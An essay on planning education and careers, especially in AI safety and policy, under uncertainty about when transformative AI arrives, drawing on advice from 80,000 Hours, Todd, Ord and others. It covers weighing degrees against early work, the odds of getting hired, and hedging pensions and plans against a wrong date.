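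The formula assumes that the student keeps the tools they started with. A student who switches to each new model as it comes out speeds up along the way, so starting sooner never makes them finish later. The rule therefore applies mainly to projects that lock in a method, such as labelling a large dataset by hand. A doctorate usually consists of several projects, and the student can choose the later ones after seeing what AI can do by then.

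His advice on risk is less convincing. He argues that AGI creates a level of risk nobody can escape, so people gain little by playing safe and should pursue whatever has the greatest upside. Suppose a steady career has a 90% chance of a payoff of 1 and a bold one has a 30% chance of a payoff of 2.5, giving expected values of 0.9 and 0.75. If AGI has an even chance of wiping out both payoffs, the values fall to 0.45 and 0.375, and the steady career is still better. A risk that falls equally on every option can't change which is best. The bold career is better only if AGI does more damage to the steady one, as it might if the steady one pays off after ten years of postdocs and the bold one pays off next year.

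Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and earned a doctorate in AI in 2012, goes further than Sohl-Dickstein. He told Business Insider that by the time someone finishes a doctorate, there will be nothing left to do in AI, and even applying AI to robotics will be solved. He gives no probability for this forecast, which covers roughly five years of research. Financial Express points instead to the strong demand for people with these doctorates. Nearly 70% of AI doctoral graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023, up from about 20% two decades earlier. That growth shows strong demand for 2023 graduates, but people who enrol in 2027 will graduate into a different market.

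Daily doctoral work is already changing. At Stanford, Sohl-Dickstein compared Claude to a very capable and willing graduate student whose research judgement is still clearly weak. He said he hardly writes code any more and seldom reads it. A doctorate that consists mostly of writing code for a supervisor now looks like poor training. One that teaches students to choose problems and question results is probably better, and he and Krishnamurthi agree on this. He tells students to let AI criticise their drafts but never write the first one, because they would be handing over the thinking along with the writing.

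Jurković also advises researchers outside AI companies who want to reduce the risks from AI to multiply the importance of their topic by the chance that an AI company will use the results. He suggests asking whether the company's staff would share the paper on their Slack. He expects outside researchers to become largely irrelevant once AI systems do most of the research. If he is right, a student's early papers could matter a lot, but the finished thesis might matter very little.

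### Medicine, law and half-finished courses

Tarifi thinks degrees in medicine and law take so long relative to the pace of AI that students may be "throwing away" years of their lives. He also says that medical schools teach outdated material and rely on memorisation. Even if he is right about the teaching, the law doesn't let a hospital allow someone to operate without a licence, however well they understand medicine. Legislatures may take far longer to change that requirement than AI takes to learn the syllabus.

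A would-be surgeon can't skip the training, so she has to choose between medicine and another career, which might also disappear. An American who starts college in 2027 would normally finish medical school in 2035 and qualify fully between 2038 and 2042, depending on the specialty. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, when the earliest of these students would qualify. But they would have been earning a salary treating patients since 2035.

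The table compares the usual American arrangements.

| Route | Usual length | Income during training | Value if abandoned halfway | Who requires the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | Most students pay fees | Some skills and transferable credits | Many employers, by custom |
| Master's degree | 1–2 years | Most students pay fees | Mainly what the student has learned | Some policy and specialist employers |
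| Science doctorate | 5–6 years | Usually a stipend | Any papers, and often a master's degree | Universities and some research employers |
| Law degree | 3 years after college | Most students pay fees | Little | The law, in most states |
| Medical training | 4 years after college, then 3–7 as a resident | Fees, then a salary | Almost nothing that helps in treating patients | The law, everywhere |
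| AI safety fellowship | A few months | Often a stipend | Contacts and part of a project | Nobody |

Someone who thinks transformative AI might arrive within five years should care nearly as much about the value of a half-finished course as about the value of a finished one. A doctorate takes longer than a law degree, but a doctoral student has an income, can publish useful work along the way and may get a master's degree if she leaves. A law student who leaves after 18 months has mostly debt. A law licence also doesn't oblige firms to hire beginners if AI can do beginners' routine research.

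Requirements vary among AI safety jobs. Blair's case shows that a well-known organisation will employ a writer without a degree, but not that it would hire a researcher without one. A friend of the student in Atlanta thought that the most demanding AI safety work at present doesn't need deep technical experience, and that work such as building the field adds more. Sohl-Dickstein, however, lists technical people in policy positions among the scarcest resources, which suggests that a technical degree would help someone who wants to advise a government.

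Some requirements have nothing to do with education. Jurković expects governments to put the most important research behind security clearances, so he tells people to stay out of debt, avoid drugs and limit unnecessary foreign contacts. A student who borrows heavily for a master's degree to strengthen her application for a government job may make it harder to get a clearance.

### Choices between staying and leaving

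A student can often take a leave of absence, which lets her start work now and keep her place. If the job goes well, she can stay in it, as Levin has stayed away from his master's degree. If the job goes badly or AI is slow to arrive, she can return to college a year or so late with some experience. She has little reason to withdraw for good if her university offers leave on reasonable terms. Before she accepts a job, she should find out how long the university will hold her place and what will happen to her scholarship, loans and visa.

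She can also look for that job while she is still enrolled. She would learn more about whether employers care about the degree from sending ten applications, which would take a few weekends, than from any general argument. If nobody makes an offer, she can ask the employers what she was missing.

A student with enough credits may also be able to graduate in three years instead of four and still get the degree. The danger is that she overloads herself. Krishnamurthi describes students who take so many courses that they start using AI to get through them. Summer courses ease the load somewhat, but they take up months she could have spent on an internship or a fellowship.

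One commenter on the Atlanta student's post suggested switching to an easier subject, guessing that a bright student could keep up good grades in mathematics or economics on about 15 hours a week. That would leave 25 hours of a 40-hour week for AI safety, or just over 60%. At about that share, Levin's policy student did as well by studying as by starting work, even when early work counted three times as much.

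The two main reasons for finishing college call for different amounts of effort. A student who wants the degree as insurance should get it with as little effort as possible. A student who accepts Krishnamurthi's argument should take the hardest courses she can manage, because an easy degree would not develop her judgement. The Atlanta student, who expected to put about 10% of full effort into classes, could justify staying only as insurance.

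Graduates who choose a master's degree over a doctorate save three or four years but give up the chance of an academic career. That choice suits someone who wants to work in policy or engineering, but not someone who wants to lead research at a place that hires only people with doctorates. In the United States, students can often start a doctorate on a stipend and leave after two years with a master's, which costs them far less than paying for one. This also lets them postpone the decision until they know more about AI and whether they like research, though leaving early may disappoint a supervisor who expected five years of work.

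People who stay in academia can change what they work on. Sohl-Dickstein suggests staying only to do something that can't be done elsewhere, and favours quick, ambitious projects with collaborators over slow, solitary exploration. His list of promising areas includes research on AI safety and on how AI models work internally. He also asks academics whether they would do anything differently if this were their last job, and whether they are in a holding pattern for a future career. A doctoral student who is enduring five dull years to become a professor is relying almost entirely on transformative AI arriving late. The risk is much smaller for a student whose project would be worth doing even if no job followed.

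## What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours has written more than any other careers organisation about how to plan for AGI arriving soon. It has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in fields such as nuclear security and global health. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on AGI.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives the reasons for the change. Staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people still had a chance to influence those rules, but few were trying. The organisation thought it could help more people try.

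80,000 Hours now does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and its job board has stricter criteria for listing such jobs, but it has kept its older articles. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career paths, from technical research to grantmaking, and also linked to pages on factory farming, global health and climate change.

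The original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" but kept the same strategy. It explained in a footnote that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gives neither period a probability above 50%, which is consistent with a substantial chance that AGI arrives after 2035 or never.

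The organisation also went ahead with Todd's book, which came out on 26 May 2026, ten years after the first edition. Todd says his views on AI take up a fairly small part of it. Most of it is about how to compare careers, whatever problem the reader cares about. On publication day, he described one of its methods in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Readers compare jobs by impact, career capital, personal fit, satisfaction, and what they would learn about which work to do next. Todd gives less weight to career capital and learning when time is short, but he never ignores them.

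### The rules in the AI guide

Todd's more specific advice comes from a guide to careers that help AGI go well, a summary of which he published in March 2025. In July 2026 the summary still said that the chance of an AI-driven technological explosion before 2030 was high enough to act on. This is consistent with the newer footnote, since a chance well below 50% can be high enough to act on. But someone who read only the guide would probably expect AGI sooner than 80,000 Hours now does.

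80,000 Hours recommends that people with some work experience, roughly those aged 25 and over, spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. At ten hours a week, the reading and meetings would take 2 to 20 weeks. The organization advises those who don't get a good job to ask people in the field how to spend the next 3 to 12 months, then follow their suggestions.

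Beginners should also make a round of applications, because some will get an entry-level job or fellowship straight away. Most will need to spend one to three years building a skill first. Todd's suggestions include policy, machine learning engineering, cybersecurity, communications and running organisations. He picked skills that would also help people find other work, even after the next wave of automation.

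One rule is that, all else equal, people under 24 should concentrate on career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those aged 25 to 30 could do either. The age boundaries are presumably approximate, since the rule omits 24-year-olds. Todd adds that a lot depends on a person's opportunities, and that it is probably better to be excellent at something for two years than mediocre at something more relevant for four.

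A student who began building skills in January 2027 would be ready between January 2028 and January 2030. If AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–35 than before 2030, as 80,000 Hours now thinks, she has a good chance of being ready in time. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, she won't be ready by then, though she might still be useful in the years that follow.

### Todd's best year to aim for

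In May 2026, Todd explained that he uses his three scenarios to choose between preparing for transformative AI to arrive early and preparing for it to arrive later. AI companies automate AI research within a few years in the fast scenario and in the early 2030s in the medium one, while the third is a long stall. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the stall looks less and less likely. In the medium scenario, building many more chips could still produce very powerful AI by the end of the 2030s, even if better software couldn't produce a sudden jump.

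People who trained properly and tried several kinds of work would do well if AI progress stalled for a long time, while in the fastest scenario it is better to do whatever is most useful in the next couple of years. Some people think everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it. Todd objected in his interview with 80,000 Hours that most people can do more in the medium scenario. He guessed, for example, that ten years in government might make a graduate 10 or 100 times as useful. He averaged the two views and concluded that people should aim for a little later than the fastest scenario. He said the best year to aim for is the one where a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI.

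He also distinguishes that year from the year AGI arrives. The Cognitive Revolution quotes him as saying that what matters is when a person can do the most good, which probably includes some years after AGI. He therefore thinks everyone should plan at least five to ten years ahead. For comparison, he mentioned a post in which Ajeya Cotra calculated that the expected length of a marriage is now ten years, counting only the years before the world becomes too strange to plan for.

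Todd said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone with only five years left. This is slightly too optimistic, because by the same calculation as for his 30% rule, breaking even takes six years, including the year of training.

His claim about the best year also needs a small correction, because where two curves cross depends on their units, and ability and leverage aren't measured in the same units. If a person's impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks in the year when the percentage gain in ability no longer offsets the percentage fall in leverage. Leverage here must account for the chance that other people have already made the important decisions.

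Todd's guess of a 10- to 100-fold gain in usefulness over ten years means improving by 26% to 58% a year. Leverage would have to fall by more than 21% a year to cancel the smaller gain and by more than 37% to cancel the larger one. Levin's weights for policy work count work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–36, which amounts to a fall of about 20% a year between the middles of those periods. At that rate, a graduate who becomes 10 times as useful would do about equally well by aiming early or late, while one who becomes 100 times as useful would clearly do better by aiming late. These figures are guesses, and few graduates who enter government end up in a really influential position.

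### Whether the age rules follow

The age rules came out more than a year before those interviews, so Todd can't have derived them from what he said there, but he may have used the same reasoning. Suppose a newcomer's ability grows by 40% in the first year and 35% in the second, with the rate continuing to fall by five percentage points a year until growth stops after eight years. The total gain would be about fivefold, well below Todd's guess for government. The table shows how much more or less the person would achieve by doing a year of work one year later.

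| Years of experience | Gain in ability over the next year | Effect of the delay if leverage falls 10% a year | Effect of the delay if leverage falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | +26% | +12% |
| 2 | 30% | +17% | +4% |
| 4 | 20% | +8% | −4% |
| 6 | 10% | −1% | −12% |

If leverage falls by 20% a year, the best time comes after three or four years of experience, and if it falls by 10%, after six. For someone who started work at 22, that means age 25 or 26 at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one, all within the range where 80,000 Hours says people could go either way. So the rules are about right for a graduate who goes straight into the field, at least on these made-up but fairly ordinary numbers.

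How fast someone is still improving at the work they plan to do is a better guide than their age to whether they should spend time learning first, especially for people who change careers. A 38-year-old chemist who moves into AI policy may improve as fast as a 22-year-old for the first few years, which would be a good reason to spend a year or two learning. A 38-year-old accountant who joins an AI safety organisation to do its accounts has little left to learn and should start at once. A 22-year-old who has already published good safety research may also be right to carry on with it.

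If leverage falls more slowly, the best time to switch from learning to doing comes later. 80,000 Hours' revised date might justify raising the switching ages a little, and METR's November findings about Anthropic might justify lowering them again. But nobody can estimate how fast leverage is falling well enough for either adjustment to mean much.

*Policy career planning*, an essay from August 2026, advises more haste than Todd does. It argues that the next one to four years are critical, and that most of what a person achieves in their career may come from a few brief opportunities. It compares these to March 2020, when some people with no special preparation for a pandemic made a difference because they were well placed and reacted fast. The essay says that a six-year doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane", and it recommends small experiments, frequent changes of plan and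 work close to where decisions are made.

That condition matters because many doctoral students do useful work long before they finish. The essay also gives only about a 10% chance that AI could fully automate its own research within a year. As evidence that people can catch up quickly, it says the writer has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on some narrow policy question in 12 months. This is plausible for questions so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. But people who tried and failed would be much less visible, so a student can't judge her own chance of success from these examples.

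### Into AI safety work in three months

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, has written a step-by-step guide to moving into AI safety work in three months. Todd described much the same method in the 80,000 Hours interview. The method begins with a crash course, using a reading list or a class from BlueDot Impact, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. Beard thinks everyone needs a couple of dozen hours of this, and suggests half an hour a day, which would take about seven weeks. By the end, the reader should be able to talk to someone at a conference for 30 minutes and come across as understanding the main problems.

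Career advisers recommend choosing a broad kind of work and trying it out in small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings. They also recommend talking to as many people in the field as possible, especially at organisations one might join. Todd suggests asking them what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job in three months' time. The next step is to apply widely, including to fellowships, which can last from three months to two years. Advisers suggest spending any spare time on a piece of public work, such as a software tool or a series of blog posts, because employers can judge that more easily than enthusiasm.

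The method suits people who already have a skill that these organisations lack. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about their shortages, many named operations, which covers management, hiring and accounting. Todd also mentions communications and policy. For example, a press officer moving to the same job at an AI safety group mainly needs to learn about AI, which may take three months or less.

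*How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect training and job hunting to take about a year, depending on their background, and to make sure they can afford it. Beard says people without much relevant experience may need to spend a year in another job first, perhaps as a software engineer or on a politician's staff. Todd suggests that anyone who applies and gets no offers spend one or two years building skills.

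### How people who switched have fared

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, the best account of what happens to experienced applicants, draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three months may be enough to become a serious applicant, but not to get hired through a process that long.

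Competition is part of the reason. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. If all applicants had equal chances, someone who applied for 27 such posts would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one. Stronger applicants have better odds. A hiring manager described routinely finding at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further. Someone who was always among those 20, and had a one-in-20 chance each time, would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one of the 27 posts. So an applicant who keeps getting rejected at the first stage should probably improve the application or the skill behind it before sending more.

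*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes one person's experience of sending many job applications. In the first four months of 2025, the applicant looked at 73 openings, applied for 27, and did seven work tests and eight interviews. The tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510. The applicant received 50 rejections during the search and found openings mainly through 80,000 Hours' job board.

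Posts also stay empty for months despite all these applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* attributes this partly to some organisations preferring to leave a job unfilled rather than hire the wrong person. Employers also look for signs of commitment that outsiders don't know how to give, such as attending certain events or using certain vocabulary. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her former officials were too rigid for AI safety work. People who expect ten years in government to multiply their usefulness by 10 or 100 may therefore see that benefit only if they stay in government and use their influence there.

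The interviewees were mostly people who had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, and people who found a job easily had less reason to respond. The advisers' own evidence is probably biased towards success. BlueDot Impact's event page, *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, says the organisation's career programme has helped more than 50 people get jobs in AI safety, but not how many took part. Todd recalls that about six of the 24 or so people at his first careers talk eventually changed their lives because of it. He also says many people who followed his 2016 advice to work on AI now hold senior positions in the field.

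One of the success stories in his book is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, went into evidence-based policy and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career shows that someone can move into AI from another field and do well. But people who ask for advice on changing career are already more likely to change it, and some would have found the same jobs without the advice. A careers service with more applicants than places could measure the effect of its advice by choosing among suitable applicants at random, then comparing those it advised with those it didn't a few years later.

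### Advisers with other aims

80,000 Hours' AI guide recommends Successif and Halcyon, which specialise in helping people change direction mid-career. Its announcement of the new strategy mentions Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations working in the areas it was leaving. Someone who wants to reduce poverty or animal suffering, and doesn't think AI changes that, would probably do better to start with one of these two.

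Many people want to know which jobs will still pay. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared six projections of how far AI could automate different occupations and found that they differed markedly. They then built their own projection from what people asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots to do in 2025. It covers 923 jobs and about 19,000 tasks, according to the slides for Steele's talk *Resilience in the AI Age* (2026). Steele and Cruz averaged five of the projections, including their own, to avoid relying on one set of assumptions.

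Projections published since 2020 consistently find that better-paid and more complex jobs tend to be more exposed to AI, so people usually have to give up some pay to reduce their exposure. Healthcare practice offers the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Among jobs where workers use Anthropic's Claude a lot, those where it assists people pay modestly more than those where it replaces their work, though Steele and Cruz warn that this may not last.

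Averaging is sensible when models disagree, but it can't remove a mistake they all share. The exposure estimates also have no dates, so a job with low exposure today could have high exposure by the time a student qualifies, particularly if robots improve. Length of training matters too, and it varies widely within healthcare, from dental hygienists to surgeons. If there is a 10% chance each year that transformative AI ends paid work, three years of training has to raise pay by more than a third to be worthwhile, and ten years has to nearly triple it. The result is a better argument for becoming a hygienist than for becoming a surgeon, at least for someone who expects AI to arrive early.

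General careers advice is rarely this detailed, but it often recommends learning to use AI. In his March 2026 talk at Utah Valley University, *Preparing Students for Careers in the Age of AI*, Small (2026) put this as "Be the human with AI!" He warned that employers tend to cut entry-level roles first, and showed a chart in which job postings fell 35 points below their pre-pandemic level. The end of a pandemic hiring boom, also marked on the chart, may explain part of the fall.

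Employers do seem to want AI fluency. In the Fortune article *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch*, Ma (2026) reports that 75% of tech job postings explicitly required it in June, up from 67% in March. Lacking it will therefore rule an applicant out of most tech jobs, though having it won't make her stand out. Learning to use AI should remain good advice for as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone, but it offers no protection after that.

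24/7 Wall St.'s *Will AI Kill Your Kid’s Career* (2026) warns parents that delaying a child's career by a year out of caution costs a year's salary and the growth on a year's savings, and that a "safe" subject the child hates may lead to an expensive change of career in her late twenties. An early arrival of transformative AI would strengthen the warning about delay. One year is 2.5% of a 40-year career, but about 10% of the working years she can expect if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year.

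Many students get very little advice of any kind. FutureEd's *Future Shock* (2026) cites a 2022 report in which more than 60% of American high-school students wished their schools told them more about their options after high school. Talking to someone who knows the local colleges and employers might help these students more than any opinion about AGI.

### Criticisms of advice built on dates

When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, it said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but that its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high. It named no conditions for reversing the strategy. One reader suggested some, such as AI investment falling below a certain amount or models failing a certain benchmark by 2030, but left the amount and the benchmark blank, which shows how hard they are to choose.

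AI has progressed so fast since then that no sensible condition of this kind would have been met yet. The change of date in early 2026 was a small test, and the organisation kept its strategy, which is reasonable if it still thinks AGI could well arrive by 2035. It would be more useful for the organisation to say what it would do if its staff came to expect AGI in 2045, so that people who have based a career on its advice could tell a minor revision from one that should change their plans.

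Another commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement regretted the loss of a careers service that people could use whatever cause they favoured. The service had spent 13 years building trust and an audience, and smaller projects could not quickly replace it. The commenter would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI, and argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still launch one, but had to decide how to use its existing staff and site. The staff member added that work on nuclear and biological risks remains very important, and that the new strategy covers it wherever it helps with the dangers of advanced AI.

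A broader objection is that people spend too much time arguing about when transformative AI will arrive, because the answer changes few of their decisions. Earlier calculations partly support this. A five-year course that doubles someone's productivity is worth taking under both Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's, so a student considering it doesn't need to know which is right. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Todd agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month. But he said that expected dates had moved so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people needed to reconsider their earlier plans.

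The campaigner who raised the objection accepted that choosing a career is one of the better reasons to think about when transformative AI might arrive. Her narrower complaint was that people who came to her for advice often said a doctorate was obviously out of the question, as if they could do nothing useful until they finished it. In her view, a doctoral student can have some authority, some income and time to organise other students. So someone who expects transformative AI soon can still draw the wrong conclusion by misjudging when in a career they can do useful work.

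Advisers who specialise in AI may also overstate the urgency. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an organisation that gives this advice, and they then work with others who agree. However, 80,000 Hours did move its date later, and Todd tells most people to aim beyond the fastest scenario. 80,000 Hours also says that not everyone should work on AI, and that people who are unsure could try it for five years and probably return to their old path afterwards. A software engineer may be able to do that, but an academic who gives up a tenure-track post is less likely to be able to return.

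A more serious problem is that advice can be good for the world but bad for the person who takes it. If each of those 670 applicants spent three hours applying, together they spent about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, on one post. An adviser who wants the field to hire the best possible people may consider that time well spent. An applicant with a family and six months' savings has to consider what happens if she is one of the 669 who are rejected. At least three of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families. Others applied while still working full time, which is slower but means losing much less if nobody hires them.

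## Planning when the date may be wrong

People who give up good salaries to move into AI safety risk being rejected, and they may also be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. A 25-year-old woman who expects it in 2029 might skip a master's degree and stop paying into her pension. If it arrives in 2045, she will be in her forties with fewer qualifications and less money than her friends. A man of the same age who expects it in 2045 might start a six-year doctorate, and if it arrives in 2029, he may have done nothing by then to reduce the risks from AI.

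### What each mistake costs

The sister can make up much of what she lost if she notices soon enough. Suppose she would have saved $3,000 a year at a return of 5% after inflation. If she starts saving again at 30, an extra $1,000 or so a year will make up the difference by 65. If she waits until 45, she will need an extra $8,000 a year. She could also take the degree at 30 and use it for most of her career.

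Money can't make up for some losses, though. She may have put off having children until it was too late, or ignored an illness that a doctor could have treated early. Her reputation could suffer too. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that people tend to dismiss anyone who names a year that then passes without incident.

If the brother wanted to reduce the risks from AI, he can't go back and do so. If he was mainly thinking of his own livelihood, he may have lost very little. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, explains why in *Personal AI Planning*. He expects serious changes from AI within two to five years and plans for them at work, but in his private life he saves for retirement and books dance gigs a year or more ahead. He argues that extremely capable AI would probably leave everyone rich or dead, so his private choices matter most if AI turns out to be only about as important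 as the internet.

Kaufman's argument works well for decisions about solar panels, but it is weaker for a translator who might lose her work in 2029 and receive no citizens' dividend.

Debt makes it worse to be wrong about the date in either direction. Someone who borrows $100,000 for a law degree may owe it just as legal pay collapses, while someone who drops out halfway owes half as much but has no degree. A person with $200,000 in savings could recover from either mistake. Visas mostly make it riskier to act too soon. A citizen can often take a leave of absence and return, but a foreign student whose visa depends on enrolment may have to leave the country and may not get back in.

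A plan that risks a year without pay is more dangerous for someone supporting children or elderly parents. Age matters too, because a 20-year-old has decades to correct a mistake, whereas a 50-year-old who resigns from a senior post may never find another like it. Older workers will also retire sooner, so transformative AI is less likely to arrive before they need their pensions.

### How some earlier plans turned out

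In 2023, around his 29th birthday, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* about how urgently to live. He would plan as if he had four years before AI progress forced him to change his work substantially, and another three before AI changed the world beyond recognition. He expected the first period to last longer, but chose a shorter figure for planning.

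His plan implied a change of work in 2027 and an unrecognisable world in 2030. The second period was supposed to begin when AI companies believed they were building models that would soon be transformative. By late 2026 several of them arguably did, so the four years he gave the first period look about right so far. It is too early to judge the three years he gave the second.

About two years into the plan, a colleague commented that by the calendar they were starting the third year of Shlegeris's imaginary degree, but that it felt more like the second. Redwood was doing less speculative research and working more with AI companies, roughly the change Shlegeris had expected to make later. The plan had been useful even though its dates were guesses, because it laid out what he should change as AI advanced.

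Ord feared that AGI was too close for *The Precipice* to be worth writing, but he had more time than he expected. The book came out in 2020, and people have had more than six years to read it.

The people who moved into AI in 2015 and 2016 also had more time than some of them may have expected. Todd told 80,000 Hours that it had seemed a good moment to move because OpenAI had been founded, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had recently been published, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Todd almost wishes he had moved too. He stayed in effective altruism because it suited his skills and because a community of people who wanted to do good could change causes later.

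Many of those who moved then are now senior, but they had a decade to get there. Their success is good evidence for entering a small field early, but much weaker evidence for skipping training. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2016 would still have had five years afterwards to build a career.

All these cases come from people whose plans worked out. People who left college for AI in 2016 and were looking for other work by 2019 seldom appear on podcasts. Zvi gives less happy examples in his 2023 essay *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He recalls that RAND Corporation staff who planned for nuclear war famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He also witnessed an earlier episode in which people made drastic choices because they thought the end was near, and cites a report of dozens of cases. He blames it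 largely on friends convincing one another.

The RAND staff may still have been reasonable. Zvi thinks their fear was perhaps not so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. The way a plan turned out doesn't prove whether it was sensible, so a few old stories can't show how much weight to give an early date.

### Keeping a plan open to change

A plan is safer if its steps are useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late. Shlegeris's main work was research that AI companies could adopt without further help from him. It would also make him an expert they might later want to hire, and prepare him to direct a team of AI researchers. To see how much of his plan depended on later years, he asked what share of his career's value he would lose if he died at the end of the first period. A doctoral student can ask the same question about the end of her second year. If she would lose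 nearly all of the value, she could try to publish something sooner.

A plan tied closely to the present may fail if AI arrives late. Knowing one company's internal politics would be useful in 2028 but perhaps useless in 2035. Ord points out that other companies may lead the field by then. Knowing how to run an organisation would probably be useful in either year.

The option to reverse a decision is valuable only if the person learns something before it expires. Suppose a student thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. Leaving college is worth 10 to her if it arrives early and 2 if it arrives late, for an average of 6. Now suppose she can return after a year, and returning is worth 7 if AI is late. If she knows by then which case she is in, she will return only if AI is late, and her average rises to 8.5. If she has learned nothing by then, she has no better basis for choosing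 than when she left, so the option adds nothing.

Real students will be somewhere in between. Ord thinks uncertainty about the date is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, so a student who waits for certainty may wait too long. But in a year she can learn whether anyone will hire her and whether she likes the work.

Todd suggests that people who get a job in AI safety reassess after one or two years. A good time to reassess is just before a commitment that is hard to undo, such as taking out next year's loan or giving up a college place. Changing plans with every new forecast would be exhausting, especially since some well-known forecasters have moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again.

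It also helps to decide in advance what would change the plan, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. The table lists some possible signs to check in a review at the end of 2027. The thresholds are rough judgements.

| Measure | Recent reading | Plan for an earlier date if | Plan for a later date if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October 2026 | It is above 80% | It is below 50% |
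| Pace of progress at Anthropic compared with before October 2025, by METR's estimate | 1.9 times as fast | It is at least 3 times as fast | It is at most 1.3 times as fast |
| Yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points | It is above 20 points | It is below 7 points |
| Employment of people aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with their peers | 19% lower | It is 30% lower | It is 10% lower |

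A straight line through OpenAI's figures for March and October 2026 reaches about 79% by the end of 2027, so passing 80% would mean that progress had continued at roughly the same pace, provided staff still give the agents similar tasks. The employment figure is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do research. It matters mostly to people worried about their own pay, who might respond to a wider gap by saving more or moving to a less exposed job.

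None of these signs should decide the matter alone. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2029. She thinks OpenAI's agents have a 75% chance of passing the 80% mark if that is going to happen and a 25% chance if it isn't. If they pass, her estimate should rise to about 56%, and if they miss, it should fall to about 13%. She might take a safety job at 56% and start a doctorate at 13%. If she would do the same thing at both figures, she doesn't need to follow this measure.

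### Covering different dates as a group

A community can prepare for several dates without each member having to do so. Ord recommends that governments and universities put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on making AI's arrival go well have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

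Whether people should specialise depends on how useful half the preparation is. Suppose two graduates each split their time between preparing for transformative AI in 2029 and preparing for it in 2045, and that half the preparation makes each of them 40% as useful as the full amount. Whichever date is right, together they do 80% of what one fully prepared person could. They would do better to each prepare fully for a different date, because one of them would then be fully prepared either way. If half the preparation made them 60% as useful, they would do better to split their time. A language or a technical field may suit specialists, while most people can learn the basics of management alongside something else.

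Someone who could work towards either date should choose based on what work is missing, not on which date is more likely. If nearly all her colleagues are preparing for 2028, she may add more by founding a research field that will mature in 2035. Funders and career advisers see more of the community's work than one graduate can, so it makes sense for them to publish the gaps they know about.

Having different people prepare for different arrival dates protects the community, but not the individuals who prepared for the wrong date. A student who left college because she expected transformative AI by 2029 may still have no degree in 2035, even if her friend's doctorate turned out to be useful. A funder who wants people to prepare for AI arriving early could offer them decent pensions, or money to return to college later.

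People in policy can also divide their time. The August 2026 essay on policy careers that likens the coming years to March 2020 advises them to work on slow tasks now, such as drafting laws, while keeping the contacts and flexibility to act in a crisis. The two go together fairly well, because if a minister wants a bill within days of a serious accident, an official who wrote one the year before can offer it at once. The essay adds that old rejections go out of date quickly, and that an idea people ignored in March 2026 might have succeeded by August.

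The essay gives no figures for how to split the time. Shlegeris planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research, 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and a little into preparing for the next period. Something similar might suit a policy worker, because if she kept most of her time free for a crisis, she could have no expertise to offer when it came.

### Savings and pensions

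Some people who expect AI soon have stopped saving for old age. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner recalls an AI safety researcher telling him in 2022 that nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. According to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wasn't paying into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. He wanted money he could access quickly in a disaster, which is a reason to keep savings outside a retirement account but not to save less.

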